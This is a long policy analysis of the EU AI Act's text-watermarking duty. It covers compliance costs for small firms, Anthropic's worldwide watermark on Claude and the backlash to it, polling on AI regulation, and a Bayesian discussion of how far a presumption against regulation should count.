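At least for a small developer, the watermark itself probably costs less than building a detector, testing it against paraphrase and translation, checking expert users' applications and documenting everything for regulators. Those other costs are mostly fixed. A hypothetical €500,000 a year would be 25% of revenue for a developer with annual sales of €2 million, but 0.005% for one with sales of €10 billion.

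Users would barely notice these costs in the price of a chatbot. Unlike a cookie banner, a watermark takes up none of their time. The loss of variety across repeated answers and the risk of an unfair accusation matter more to them, but nobody has estimated the monetary value of either.

### Small firms and open models

About half of the first 190 or so signatories of the Code were small or recently founded, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*. So the Code is within reach of some small companies. But far more of these signatories signed the section for deployers than the section for providers. The list also leaves out companies that looked at the requirements and decided not to sign.

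How much a small provider has to do depends on where it gets its model. An app that uses Claude receives text that is already marked, and an app that uses OpenAI's models can switch the mark on. A company that builds a chatbot on an open model has to add its own mark and supply a detector. Free software can help add the mark, but the default watermark in the program vLLM is the one that made repeated short answers almost always identical in Guo and colleagues' tests, so a small company that switched it on could make its product noticeably worse.

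Article 50 does not cover developers who publish only a model, so much of the burden falls on the smaller companies that build on such models. Some may decide it is easier to rent a model from a large American provider that has already dealt with marking.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that, similarly, websites moved to large technology vendors that could handle compliance under the GDPR, and the market became more concentrated. There is no evidence yet that the marking duty has had this effect, and it is much narrower than the GDPR. But the Commission could watch for the effect by tracking which models European start-ups use.

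### Has Article 50 kept any product out of Europe?

There seem to be no public cases of a company withholding or delaying an AI product in the EU because of Article 50. A large developer that kept a product out because of the article's marking duty would probably have said so publicly, since companies have openly blamed other European rules. In 2024, Apple held back several iPhone features in the EU, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. Meta withheld a model that could process images, citing Europe's unpredictable regulation.

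The evidence covers only four months, though, and the extension for older systems ended days ago, on 2 December. A small developer outside Europe might also block European users without saying why. Still, a large company has little reason to leave a market of 450 million people over a rule it can satisfy by changing how its software picks random numbers.

The rule has also reduced choice for Claude's customers, who can't turn off its watermark, as Barnes & Thornburg point out. OpenAI lets its business customers choose whether to have a watermark. The Act does not require Anthropic to mark text used only outside the EU, so much of this loss of choice results from how the company decided to comply.

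### How a European rule reaches everyone

Anthropic says it applies the mark worldwide because it doesn't "yet have a durable way to scope it by region". It is evaluating other approaches and may change this later. This explains why users outside Europe get the mark, but not why they can't switch it off.

A text watermark is hard to limit to Europe because the duty applies to any output that reaches the EU, wherever it was requested. Someone in Boston may ask Claude for a report and email it to a client in Paris. A Brazilian company may use Claude to run an app with customers in Portugal. Anthropic would know where the request came from but often not where the text would end up. If it guessed wrongly too often, it could face a fine based on its worldwide turnover.

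Bradford calls this spread of European standards the "Brussels Effect". It is strongest when a company finds one product cheaper than two. Apple had little reason to make a separate iPhone with an old port for the rest of the world. Johnson describes the same saving for companies that apply the GDPR to all their customers. He also notes that foreign companies sometimes comply more carefully than European ones, possibly because the fines depend on global revenue. UNU expects Anthropic also saves money by building and testing only one version of its system.

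OpenAI's EU-only rollout in ChatGPT shows that a company can separate the EU from its other markets. This approach gives more people a choice, but it relies on business customers to know their legal duties and switch the mark on.

Applying the mark worldwide increases both its benefits and its drawbacks. A university in Brazil may eventually be able to check essays for Claude's mark, although Brazil has no such rule. A novelist in Japan may get less varied drafts because of a law that Japanese voters had no part in making. The Commission had no estimate of these effects even for Europe, and EU lawmakers have little reason to count them elsewhere.

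Giving every Claude user the watermark also makes the rule harder to evaluate, because nobody can compare marked users in Europe with unmarked ones in America. The GDPR studies had the same problem. OpenAI has limited its watermark to the EU, which preserves a comparison group. The company could compare how often European and American users cancel, complain or regenerate an answer before and after the October rollout, and the Commission could ask it to publish the results.

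## Does the public presume against such rules?

The public mostly does not presume against such rules. In recent polls, large majorities in the EU, the United States and Britain want AI regulated or want to know when content is AI-made. Americans are much more divided on regulation in general, and about four in ten hold something close to the presumption against regulation, the view that people should assume a technology mandate does harm until someone shows otherwise. Many of the customers who complained about Claude's watermark in August 2026 also assumed harm, but there is little reason to think they were typical of the public.

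### Labels are popular

The polling company Verasight asked 1,509 American adults whether they favoured or opposed "requiring clear labels" on content that AI had generated or heavily modified (*Clear labels for AI-generated content have broad support*, 2025). 71% were in favour, 50% of them strongly. Only 6% were opposed, and the rest were neutral or unsure.

In Britain, YouGov asked 2,014 adults in February 2026 whether journalists should disclose various uses of AI.

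| How the journalist used AI | Britons who want disclosure |
|---|---|
| News article published without a human editor | 91% |
| News article with a human editor involved | 80% |
| Images or graphics | 79% |
| Article summaries | 71% |
| Ideas for articles | 60% |
| Proofreading | 49% |

Most Britons therefore want more disclosure than the AI Act requires, since the Act exempts properly edited articles. But YouGov asked what journalists should do, and some people who want disclosure may not want a law requiring it.

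Labelling looks less urgent when people have to choose between several measures. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS, 2026) describes an online survey of 25,904 EU citizens in June 2026. According to Politis' *Europeans Demand Stronger Action on Children's Online Safety*, 38% named clear labels on AI content as a priority for tackling false information, fewer than named tougher sanctions for illegal content (44%) or stronger rules for platforms (40%). The other 62% didn't necessarily oppose labels.

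All these questions are about visible disclosure. The closest to a question about watermarks is in JUST Capital's *Why 93% of Investors Support AI Watermarking*, which reports that 81% of Americans said in spring 2026 that companies should use a watermark to indicate AI-generated content. Many of them may have pictured the pattern stamped across a stock photograph. No poll seems to have asked about an invisible mark in chatbot text that only approved organisations can check, so public support for visible labels is much better established than support for text watermarks.

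### Distrust of regulation, except for AI

The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* (2026) reports that 80% of Europeans in the EU's annual survey on digital policy wanted AI "carefully regulated to ensure safety", even if developers faced some constraints. Only 15% wanted as few restrictions as possible, even at some risk to safety.

Americans give similar answers. YouGov surveyed 1,116 adult citizens in March 2026 and asked each about 25 randomly chosen industries (*Industry Regulation*, 2026). Of the 683 asked about AI, 79% wanted more regulation and 5% wanted less. Even among Republicans, 77% wanted more. A University of Pennsylvania survey also found that majorities in both parties said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI (Weingarten, *Most Americans say government regulates AI ‘too little,’ survey shows*, 2026).

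The answers are very different when pollsters ask about government or regulation in general.

| Question to Americans | More sceptical answer | Less sceptical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation of business (Pew, 2024) | Usually does more harm than good: 40% | Necessary to protect the public interest: 58% |
| Amount of business regulation (Gallup, 2024) | Too much: 42% | About right or too little: 55% |
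| Role of government (Gallup, 2025) | Does too much: 51% | Should do more: 40% |
| Regulation of AI (YouGov, 2026) | Should be less: 5% | Should be more: 79% |

The Pew Research Center's question is the best test of a general presumption because it is about what regulation usually does. Four in ten is a large minority. Gallup has asked its question for more than two decades and has never found more than half of Americans saying there is too much regulation of business.

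Many people must think there is too much regulation of business and still want more regulation of AI. In September 2024, Gallup found that 69% of Republicans and people leaning towards the party thought there was too much business regulation. In March 2026, YouGov found that 77% of Republicans wanted more regulation of AI. If Gallup's figure was still accurate then, at least 46% of Republicans held both views, since 69 and 77 add up to 46 more than 100. That would be at least two-thirds of the Republicans who thought there was too much regulation. The estimate is rough, because the polls define Republicans differently and YouGov's figure comes from only 171 people. Republicans may also have become happier with regulation in general after Donald Trump returned to office.

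Opinions about government in general depend heavily on who runs it. According to Gallup's *Record-High 62% Say U.S. Government Has Too Much Power*, the share of Democrats who thought the federal government had too much power rose from 25% to 66% in the year Trump returned to office. Their answers on whether government should do more to solve problems barely changed, so they had not turned against government action in general.

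All the evidence of general distrust is American. There seems to be no equally direct recent survey question for the EU or Britain, so the contrast between general and specific views may be weaker there.

### Cookie banners or deepfakes

People asked about EU technology rules will probably view them less favourably if they think of cookie banners than if they think of deepfakes. The banners are a daily nuisance with a modest benefit. By contrast, 87% of Europeans agree that online manipulation, including deepfakes, threatens democracy, according to the European Commission's *Children’s protection online is high priority for 92% of Europeans* (2026). No poll seems to have tested this by reminding one randomly chosen group of banners and another of deepfakes.

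YouGov's British poll comes closest, because the same people answered about every use of AI. In that poll, 91% supported disclosure for an unedited article, but only 49% did for proofreading. In YouGov's American poll, 79% wanted more regulation of AI, compared with 53% for "technology" and 37% for "consumer electronics", the category that includes phone chargers. But only 6% wanted less regulation of consumer electronics, and for every industry in the published results, more people wanted more regulation than wanted less.

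People also answer differently when a question mentions a drawback of regulation. *Scott Rasmussen's Number of the Day for August 4, 2025* reports that 51% of American voters thought it was more important to relax regulation so that companies could compete globally than to keep strict rules, while 33% preferred strict rules. The European question about AI also mentions a drawback, but only for developers, and Verasight's question mentions none.

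In OpenAI's 2023 survey of ChatGPT users, described earlier, nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked their text and a rival did not. That is far more than the 6% who oppose labels in Verasight's poll, though the two questions are too different to compare directly. People seem to like disclosure more when it applies to what they read than to what they write.

### The reaction to Claude's watermark

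The general press had covered Anthropic's announcement by 11 August, including in Euronews' *EU rules force Anthropic to expose AI writing worldwide* (2026). *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Everything Claude Writes* (2026), from SmarterX, describes criticism from "well beyond the usual AI circles". SmarterX's founder, Paul Roetzer, was surprised that people who rarely comment on AI news were upset about a technology that had existed for four years.

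Mowshowitz, who supports Anthropic's watermark, wrote a post on why people were so angry about what he considered "approximately nothing". He thinks the main reason was hostility to the company, since Google's watermark had provoked no such anger. People called Anthropic's quiet announcement secretive, but he thinks a louder one would only have tied watermarking more closely to the company. One person he quotes considers the distrust of Anthropic legitimate, but thinks people then look for reasons to be upset at everything it does.

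However, Mowshowitz also cites an informal survey in which most of the concern was about the method. He reconciles the two by arguing that distrust of the company made people less willing to believe its explanation. This is plausible, but Anthropic also differed from Google in ways that could explain some of the anger. It sells to many people who write for a living, and it told them plainly that the watermark would cover text they had only asked Claude to edit.

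People who didn't believe the watermark could be harmless were often making an honest mistake. Mowshowitz thinks it natural to assume that a watermark must make the text worse. Some explanations added to the confusion. One of Aaronson's readers traced much of Gruber's account to a web page that mainly demonstrates red-green lists, a different kind of watermark. At least one critic withdrew the criticism after running a test.

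Other customers objected on principle to any change made for someone else's benefit. One compared the watermark to digital rights management, the software locks that stop people from copying films and games. Mowshowitz replies that those locks often make a product worse, while this watermark doesn't. He adds that companies already make thousands of decisions about a model unrelated to what a particular customer wants, and customers notice very few of them.

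### Gruber and the secret key

In his follow-up on Daring Fireball, Gruber said he would object even if the watermark didn't reduce quality "one iota", because companies apply it "secretly, behind users' backs". He thinks a useful watermark would be one anyone can check, whereas these depend on secrets the companies hold.

This is a stronger objection than his argument about word choice, and the watermark's defenders didn't really answer it. Mowshowitz and Aaronson both assumed anyone would be able to use Anthropic's detector. Mowshowitz even advised worried writers to check their text before publishing, which most still can't do. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that OpenAI has restricted its detector too, partly because of the risk of false positives and missed watermarks.

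Mowshowitz's greatest concern is that cheats will keep editing text and running it through a detector until the mark disappears, then cite the negative result in their defence. An open detector would make that easier, which is a reason to restrict access besides unreliable results. But Gruber's complaint is about who can check the mark. A rule that gave everyone access would partly answer it, so the complaint isn't an argument against mandates in general.

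Gruber also thinks people should judge writing by its quality and stop caring who or what wrote it. Most Britons evidently do care, since 72% of respondents in YouGov's poll said they would be less likely to read an article if AI had written part of it.

### Writers who wanted to opt out

The blogger behind Rands in Repose, who wrote the management book *Managing Humans*, complained in *RIP Claude* (2026) that there was "no way to opt out" of the watermark, even for paying businesses. He writes his own books but has Claude proofread and do research, and he was furious that this help could leave a watermark in his text. He planned to keep all of Claude's text out of his projects and was looking for a replacement for writing-related work. He didn't mind a watermark in code, because he doesn't claim to have written the code himself.

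His readers disagreed with each other. One saw no downside unless people were passing off AI text as their own. Another compared any use of AI in creative work to a pub watering down its beer, and said customers who notice won't care how little water was added. That comment gives writers some reason to worry. The Scholarly Kitchen (2026) similarly predicts that people will make uninformed snap judgements about marked text.

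Other critics probably just didn't want to get caught using AI, as Mowshowitz suspects. A comment quoted by Monash Lens goes further and claims that people could object only because they want to lie. Michael Lopp, who wrote *Managing Humans*, is a counterexample to that claim, since he openly described how he uses Claude.

His complaint is partly about Anthropic's choices, since the Act doesn't require marks on standard edits or on text that stays outside the EU. A general opt-out for chatbot users in Europe would be harder to justify, because the people most likely to opt out would include those whose text the detector is meant to find.

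### What Brussels might demand next

Some Americans accepted that the watermark was harmless but disliked having the EU decide what their software does. They worried that if Europe could impose a charging port and then a watermark, it might later demand something worse. Practical Ecommerce warned that a system for detecting AI-generated content could lead to censorship of that content.

Mowshowitz takes this worry more seriously than most of the others. He answers that the EU is a huge market and has always had some say over products sold there. Political pressure from the United States limits that influence, and in the extreme case companies can withdraw a service from Europe, as some already have. He worries that the EU could act against small open models that have no watermark, or that some government could impose political requirements on what AI writes. But he predicts that the leading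 American companies wouldn't apply such requirements worldwide and would at least threaten to block European users.

OpenAI's EU-only watermark in ChatGPT supports part of this answer. Anthropic applied its watermark worldwide, but companies would lose much more by applying a censorship rule everywhere, so OpenAI's choice is probably the better guide to how they would respond to one.

### The drafters' reply and Aaronson's thanks

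*The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Euractiv article in which two of the experts who led the drafting of the Code replied to the critics. Kalina Bontcheva said that quality suffers only in very short texts, which is why the drafters had discussed a threshold with the major providers and set it at 200 tokens. Dino Pedreschi agreed, and a Commission spokesperson also rejected the claim that the rules make AI writing worse.

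Their conclusion is right for a distortion-free watermark, but their reason is odd, because such a watermark doesn't lower the quality of short texts on average either. The Code's threshold concerns detection. The reply could also have alarmed Claude's users, since Claude's short answers carry the watermark too.

Aaronson, whose scheme OpenAI had declined to use, was delighted and wrote, "Thanks, EU!" He has an interest in seeing his invention used, but he acknowledged that people can remove the mark with a little work.

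### What the anger says about the public

Online comments are good evidence of why people object. People who complained about proofreading and the missing opt-out identified real problems that a poll about "clear labels" would never have revealed. But counting angry comments is a poor way to estimate how many people are angry.

Suppose that 5% of 100,000 customers dislike a change. If one in five of them posts about it, compared with one in 200 of the other customers, they will write 1,000 hostile posts and the others will write 475 neutral or friendly ones. About two-thirds of the posts will be hostile, although 95% of customers don't mind the change. A very unpopular opinion can also have many supporters if the population is large. In Verasight's poll, only 2.5% of American adults strongly opposed compulsory labels, but that is more than six million people.

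The AI Report, a newsletter, asked its readers whether they were less likely to use Claude after the announcement. *Claude AI Watermark* (Lawson, 2026) reports that 57% of the 187 respondents said yes. Readers chose whether to respond, and they could not say they were more likely to use it. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about seven points, so the result couldn't reliably show a majority. Monash Lens reports that many users cancelled their subscriptions, but gives no figure.

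Vocal groups also complain when the EU relaxes its rules. In June 2026, Greenpeace, European Digital Rights and other organisations protested outside the Commission against weakening the EU's technology laws, The Brussels Times reports. That protest might suggest that Europeans want stricter rules, which fits the polls better, but the protesters weren't a representative sample either.

The angry customers still deserve some weight beyond their numbers, because a watermark can harm them more. Half of Europeans never use AI at work, according to the EU survey, and they lose almost nothing by supporting a watermark. A novelist who uses Claude for proofreading could lose readers over it. A random survey of paying customers would show how common that concern is, provided the question explained the watermark's average effect on quality and the limits on who can check for it. Neither Anthropic nor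 OpenAI seems to have published such a survey since their watermarks began.

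## How much should a presumption against regulation count when the effects are small?

A presumption against regulation should count for quite a lot where the evidence is vague, but for almost nothing where somebody has measured the effect precisely or knows how it arises. Critics of Claude's watermark have mostly applied the presumption to the quality of the writing, where it matters least. They would have a stronger case if they applied it to the claim that marking text reduces deception.

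### A belief and a rule for deciding

People use the word "default" to mean either a prior or a burden of proof. A prior is the probability someone gives to a claim before considering the evidence at hand. One example is the prediction that technology mandates usually do harm, which a good record of past mandates could confirm or refute. A burden of proof is a rule about who has to produce evidence and what happens if they can't.

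A juror in a criminal trial who thinks there is an 80% chance that the defendant is guilty should acquit, because the law treats convicting an innocent person as much worse than freeing a guilty one. The presumption of innocence therefore doesn't depend on most defendants being innocent. Similarly, someone could expect most technology mandates to do a little good and still want lawmakers to prove the case for each one.

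Lawmakers can express a burden of proof as a number. Suppose that imposing a bad rule would do three times as much harm as failing to adopt a good one. Lawmakers should then act only if they are more than 75% sure that the rule is good, since 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. If both mistakes are equally harmful, anything above 50% is enough. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, applies a more elaborate version of this reasoning to AI. He compares the expected harm of wrongly blocking an innovation with that of wrongly allowing it, and finds that when neither is much larger, the best policy is to wait and monitor.

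Extreme positions don't fit this calculation, because they imply that one of the two harms is infinite. Kaivanto quotes a version of the precautionary principle that would stop an activity until science shows that the damage "will not occur", which is more certainty than even criminal courts require.

### The best case for presuming against a rule

Adam Thierer, an American technology-policy analyst, is the best-known advocate of a default against regulation. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argues that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. Nobody knows in advance which uses will be valuable, so people have to find out by trial and error. When a rule prevents a trial, nobody learns what it would have shown, so the loss goes unseen. His main example is the early internet, where the rules barred commercial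 use for years, probably because the people who wrote them couldn't imagine the benefits. Nobody could see what the ban had prevented until it ended.

This is mainly an argument about the burden of proof. The case for a pessimistic prior depends more on what regulators know. According to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), AI abilities advance faster than the evidence of their effects. Earlier research describes the risk of "information capture", in which companies gain control over a decision by supplying large amounts of complex information. Text watermarks are a fair example, since the companies know how many keys they use and the public doesn't. But regulators who lack information can make rules too weak as well as too strict, so their ignorance is a better reason to expect mistakes than overregulation.

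Rules are also hard to get rid of, as cookie banners show. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) asks how to protect the future from the law, instead of the usual question of how law can withstand technological change. The International Center for Law & Economics would have regulators act only where they can demonstrate a market failure and the benefits exceed the costs, and it wants AI rules to expire unless lawmakers renew them. Article 50 has no expiry date. Adding one would make its supporters prove their case again with better evidence.

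Finally, some people value the freedom to experiment for its own sake. They can reasonably ask for a justification even when they expect a rule to do slightly more good than harm, just as most people would want a reason before the police searched their car, even if the search was quick.

The argument about repeal applies more strongly to the marking duty than the argument about lost experiments, which is fairly weak here because a company can launch the same chatbot with or without a mark. Even Thierer might not reject the duty outright. In his 2025 evidence to Congress, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, he attacked Europe's "regulate-first" approach but accepted that Congress could consider "light-touch" federal rules, which might include transparency requirements. He also wanted existing and new policies to face strict cost-benefit analysis, which nobody carried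 out for the marking duty.

### The best case against the presumption

A presumption against rules rests on the assumption that things are going reasonably well without them, which is a poor assumption where a market failure exists. If competition stops companies from marking text even though everyone would gain from it, leaving them alone also does harm, and that harm is as invisible as Thierer's lost experiments.

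If regulators wait for proof of harm, the harm may also happen first. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that demanding too much evidence before regulating can make that evidence harder to get. They distinguish "substantive" rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from "process" rules, which limit how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They say a lack of evidence may be a good reason to delay a ban, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce information. Their list of 15 such rules includes watermarks and labels on AI content.

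This is a good argument for letting researchers use the detectors, but a weaker one for the watermark itself. A watermark produces evidence only if somebody can detect it, and few people currently can. It also goes into every answer, which makes it more intrusive than filing a report with a regulator. Casper and colleagues rightly warn that policymakers neglect effects that are hard to measure, but those effects also include lost variety and products that nobody launched.

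Another reason to act early is the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, nobody knows enough about its effects to regulate it well, and by the time they do, it is too entrenched to change easily. In *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, Eguiluz and Laukyte (2025) think the AI Act resolves this by acting early but flexibly. They call "thoughtful and adaptive" regulation the foundation of innovation. This is nearly true by definition, since few people would call a rule thoughtful if it had done a lot of damage, so it doesn't help predict whether a particular new rule will be thoughtful.

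The law professor Cass Sunstein made what may be the most damaging criticism of the presumption, although he aimed it at supporters of precaution. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) rejects the strong form of precaution because it "leads in no direction at all". Requiring proof of safety for every risky step would forbid regulating, not regulating and everything in between, because each carries some risk. People believe the principle gives guidance only because they look at some risks and ignore others.

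A strong presumption against regulation applies the precautionary principle to laws instead of technologies, as when someone would reject every law until its supporters prove it harmless. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) suggests that regulation can itself be seen as a technology, with its own benefits and harmful side effects. Sunstein replies that doing nothing has risks too.

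The moderate versions survive this criticism. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Under a moderate presumption against regulation, lawmakers would count the innovations a rule might prevent. Kaivanto points out that the two are compatible, since together they require only a complete account of the harm from both kinds of mistake. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, also look for a middle course, in which governments avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building their capacity to act later.

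### The reversal test

Sunstein attributes part of the appeal of precaution to loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than missing out on an equal gain. Claude's customers could feel they were losing unmarked text, while a teacher who has never had a reliable detector is less likely to feel deprived of one.

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a way to check for such bias towards the status quo. It cites a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Offered several combinations of price and reliability, 60.2% of the group with the more reliable supply preferred what they already had, and 5.7% wanted the other group's cheaper service. In the group with the less reliable supply, 58.3% preferred what they had, and 5.8% wanted the more reliable service. It is unlikely that both groups happened to have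 what suited them.

In the reversal test, someone who thinks it would be bad to increase something has to say whether it would also be bad to reduce it. If they oppose both changes, they need to explain why the present amount is best. A person who opposes any new technology mandate but would keep every existing one owes this explanation. Thierer doesn't, because he would happily have fewer mandates. Passing the test shows that he isn't merely attached to the present, but it doesn't show that he is right about watermarks.

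The test also applies to supporters: if they would neither raise nor lower the Code's threshold of 200 tokens, they have to explain why it should be 200. They can answer that detection becomes unreliable below that length, which is the kind of reason Bostrom and Ord ask for. Bostrom and Ord also accept that the expense and effort of a change can justify keeping the status quo, as with America's reluctance to adopt the metric system.

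A variation on their test helps separate the objections to watermarks. Suppose that chatbots had always used a random number generator that happened to make their text detectable, and that a company now offered to replace it with one that didn't. Few people would expect the replacement to improve the prose, but some would want it to hide their use of AI. So the objection about quality seems to depend on the watermark being new, but the objection about privacy doesn't and deserves to be weighed separately.

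### What EU law presumes

The EU has its own burden of proof, the principle of proportionality. Under Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, EU action must not go beyond what is necessary to achieve the objectives of the treaties. Lawmakers should therefore choose the least burdensome measure that would achieve their purpose. This burden does not rest on a prior belief that regulation usually fails, so it applies equally to someone who thinks EU laws are usually excellent.

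The marking duty would probably survive a proportionality challenge in court, because where lawmakers have to make complicated political and economic choices, the Court of Justice generally strikes down a measure only if it is "manifestly inappropriate". But lawmakers applying proportionality themselves face the awkward question of whether detectors such as Pangram already achieve most of what the duty is meant to achieve. They nearly do for long texts written wholly by AI, so the case for the duty depends on how much the remaining cases matter.

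The Commission also follows an "innovation principle", which an industry group began promoting in 2013. In the group's wording, whenever the EU considers a policy, the policy's effect on innovation "should be fully assessed and addressed". Kaivanto writes that this principle guided the development of the AI Act. Yet nobody fully assessed the marking duty. That is a fair criticism of how the EU made the rule, but very weak evidence that the rule does harm.

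### How evidence changes a prior

The numbers in this example are invented. An effect of 0 means that a rule makes no difference to users, and −1 means a loss that most of them would notice. Before seeing a measurement of the effect, a critic of regulation expects it to be −1, with a standard deviation of 1, which leaves a 16% chance that the rule does some good.

The critic's new estimate should be an average of the prior and the measurement, with each weighted by its precision. Precision is 1 divided by the square of the standard deviation or standard error. The prior has a precision of 1. A careful measurement of +0.01 with a standard error of 0.02 has a precision of 1/0.02², or 2,500, so the new estimate is

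(−1 × 1 + 0.01 × 2,500) / 2,501 = +0.0096.

A rough measurement of +0.5 with a standard error of 2 has a precision of only 0.25, which gives

(−1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25) / 1.25 = −0.7.

| | Precise measurement | Vague measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Measured effect | +0.01 | +0.5 |
| Standard error | 0.02 | 2 |
| Weight of the measurement | 99.96% | 20% |
| Critic's new estimate | +0.01 | −0.7 |
| Chance that the rule does good | 68% | 22% |

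The vague study found a benefit 50 times as large as the precise study did, yet the critic still expects harm after seeing it. After the precise study, the critic's prior no longer affects the estimate. A supporter who began at +1 instead of −1 would also end at +0.01, so the two would agree. After the vague study, the supporter would end at +0.9, and the two would remain almost as far apart as before.

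A very confident critic is harder to persuade. With a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the critic would still expect a slight harm of −0.03 after the precise measurement. But the result would be about ten standard deviations from the critic's prediction, so the critic should probably reconsider the prior as well as the estimate.

*The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) calls the initial legal default "the crucial issue". The default is crucial before anyone has useful evidence, but it matters less as the evidence improves.

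### Quality, variety and deception

The quality of single answers resembles the precise case. Google's comparison of 20 million Gemini responses largely rules out a noticeable loss in user ratings. The comparison removes only the prior about ratings, which is what Google measured, so someone could still be pessimistic about literary style. But neither the mathematics of a distortion-free watermark nor a general suspicion of Brussels gives a reason to expect worse style on average.

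People with opposite views of regulation should both expect watermarking to reduce answer diversity, since a shared key makes repeated answers more alike. The size of the loss in Claude or ChatGPT is uncertain, and the GDPR's record provides very little evidence about it. A prior about how companies treat side effects that their customers can't easily see would be more useful, and it could reasonably be rather pessimistic.

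The benefit of reduced deception is vague. Nobody has measured how much marks on text reduce fraud or manipulation, and a hidden mark that nobody checks can't have even the small effects of a visible label. Without such measurements, the conclusion depends on the prior, and critics are entitled to start with a sceptical one.

The prior still shouldn't be −1. Marks would increase deception only if readers trusted unmarked text too much or cheats used a clean result in their defence. Both could happen, but neither seems likely to outweigh everything else. A small but very uncertain benefit seems a reasonable guess. Someone who puts the burden of proof on lawmakers can say they haven't met it for text, while others will compare that small expected benefit with the costs.

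### What is a watermark an example of?

A prior usually comes from the record of similar cases, but a watermark requirement resembles several kinds of rule. It is an EU technology mandate, like the GDPR and cookie consent rules, which have a mixed record at best. It is also a disclosure rule, like food labelling, and an invisible technical standard, rather like the chemical marker that EU law requires in diesel sold at a reduced tax rate. That marker lets inspectors catch people who use the fuel illegally. Engines run the same with it, and honest drivers have no reason to think about it. Criminals try to remove the marker, as some people try to remove watermarks.

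The next table gives each comparison class an invented prior and combines it with the two measurements from the example.

| The watermark as | Prior (and standard deviation) | After the precise measurement | After the vague measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| An EU technology mandate | −1 (1) | +0.01 | −0.70 |
| A disclosure rule | +0.1 (0.3) | +0.01 | +0.11 |
| An invisible technical standard | 0 (0.2) | +0.01 | 0.00 |

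The choice of comparison class largely determines the answer when the evidence is vague, but makes no difference when the evidence is precise. With vague evidence, people can therefore argue about a watermark for a long time when they actually disagree about what to compare it with.

None of the classes is the correct one, so it is more useful to ask what caused the harm in each and whether the watermark shares that feature. Cookie banners waste people's time, which a watermark doesn't. The GDPR seems to have been hardest on small firms, and the duty to provide a detector could be too. The Code could discourage better ways of identifying AI text, much as the charger rule may discourage better connectors, though the Code allows alternatives. The record of EU mandates is therefore more useful for identifying possible harms than for estimating their size.

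### When the mechanism is known

Suppose 30% of the cars from a certain dealer have a faulty engine. A buyer who knows nothing else should assume a 30% risk. But if a good mechanic takes the engine apart and finds nothing wrong, the dealer's record hardly matters for the engine any more, though it still matters for the brakes, which the mechanic didn't check.

The average result of EU mandates, like the dealer's record, is a substitute for knowing how this particular rule works. We do know how the watermark affects a single answer, because there is a proof that each word's average probability stays the same. Facts about other mandates, such as cookie banners, can't change that proof.

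The formula can't predict how universities will treat a student whose essay carries a mark, how strictly national authorities will read the Code, or whether small firms will give up on open models. These outcomes depend on people and institutions, so experience with earlier rules is the best available guide. A critic who accepts the mathematics can still be pessimistic about all three outcomes.

### Counting the prior twice

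It is reasonable to interpret ambiguous evidence in light of a prior. If a stranger and a trusted friend report the same unlikely event, most people believe the friend more readily. But it is a mistake to count the resulting interpretation as new support for the prior.

In the example with the vague measurement, the critic began at −1, saw a result of +0.5 and correctly arrived at −0.7. If the critic then treats −0.7 as a separate finding of harm and combines it with the original prior, the estimate becomes −0.83. The chance that the rule does good falls to 11%, which is lower than the 16% before any measurement. The critic has become more confident of harm even though the only evidence pointed to a benefit.

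Something like this happened in the argument about Claude, where Mowshowitz describes a user who claimed to have noticed a loss of quality, apparently by reasoning that careful writers think hard about their words. Someone who expects a watermark to make prose worse will blame it for every clumsy sentence, although unmarked models write clumsy sentences too. Supporters of watermarks might likewise take a fall in detected cheating as proof that the marks deter students, and a rise as proof that the marks are catching them.

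Researchers have had a similar dispute about the record of regulation itself. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics said governments had regulated something harmless. They counted a case as a false alarm only if authorities had acted and later evidence gave "high confidence" that the activity hadn't posed the suspected risk. Four cases met this definition, including saccharin and the American swine flu campaign of 1976. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. Hansen and Tickner concluded that the fear of false alarms was "misplaced".

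Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, had already objected that the criteria in an earlier version of the study counted many highly uncertain risks as "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, which could explain why so few false alarms turned up.

About a third of the 88 cases are unsettled. If all of those were harmless, there would be about 33 false alarms instead of four, or 38% of the total instead of 5%. People will tend to see the unsettled cases as risks if they trust regulators and as false alarms if they don't, as the critics who listed them did, but neither reading is evidence about regulators. The list was also a collection of complaints, mostly about health and the environment, so even a firm count wouldn't show how often technology mandates go wrong.

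A simple protection is to decide in advance what result would change one's mind. Before seeing any figures, a critic could state how large an increase in regenerated answers among users given watermarked text would show harm, and agree to drop the complaint if the increase turned out to be smaller.

### What "no significant difference" leaves open

A study that finds no statistically significant difference hasn't shown that there is no difference. Neither measurement in the example is statistically significant, because neither is far enough from zero to rule out chance. But the 95% range for the precise one runs from −0.03 to +0.05, which excludes any loss that users would notice, while the range for the vague one runs from −3.4 to +4.4, which includes both large losses and large gains.

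The useful result is therefore a bound, an amount that any loss is probably smaller than. Before they begin, researchers can choose the smallest loss that would matter, then check whether the whole range of plausible losses is below it. The bound is fairly tight for ratings of Gemini's answers, but the public has no bound for the variety of Claude's answers, and the statement "our testing found no impact" doesn't provide one.

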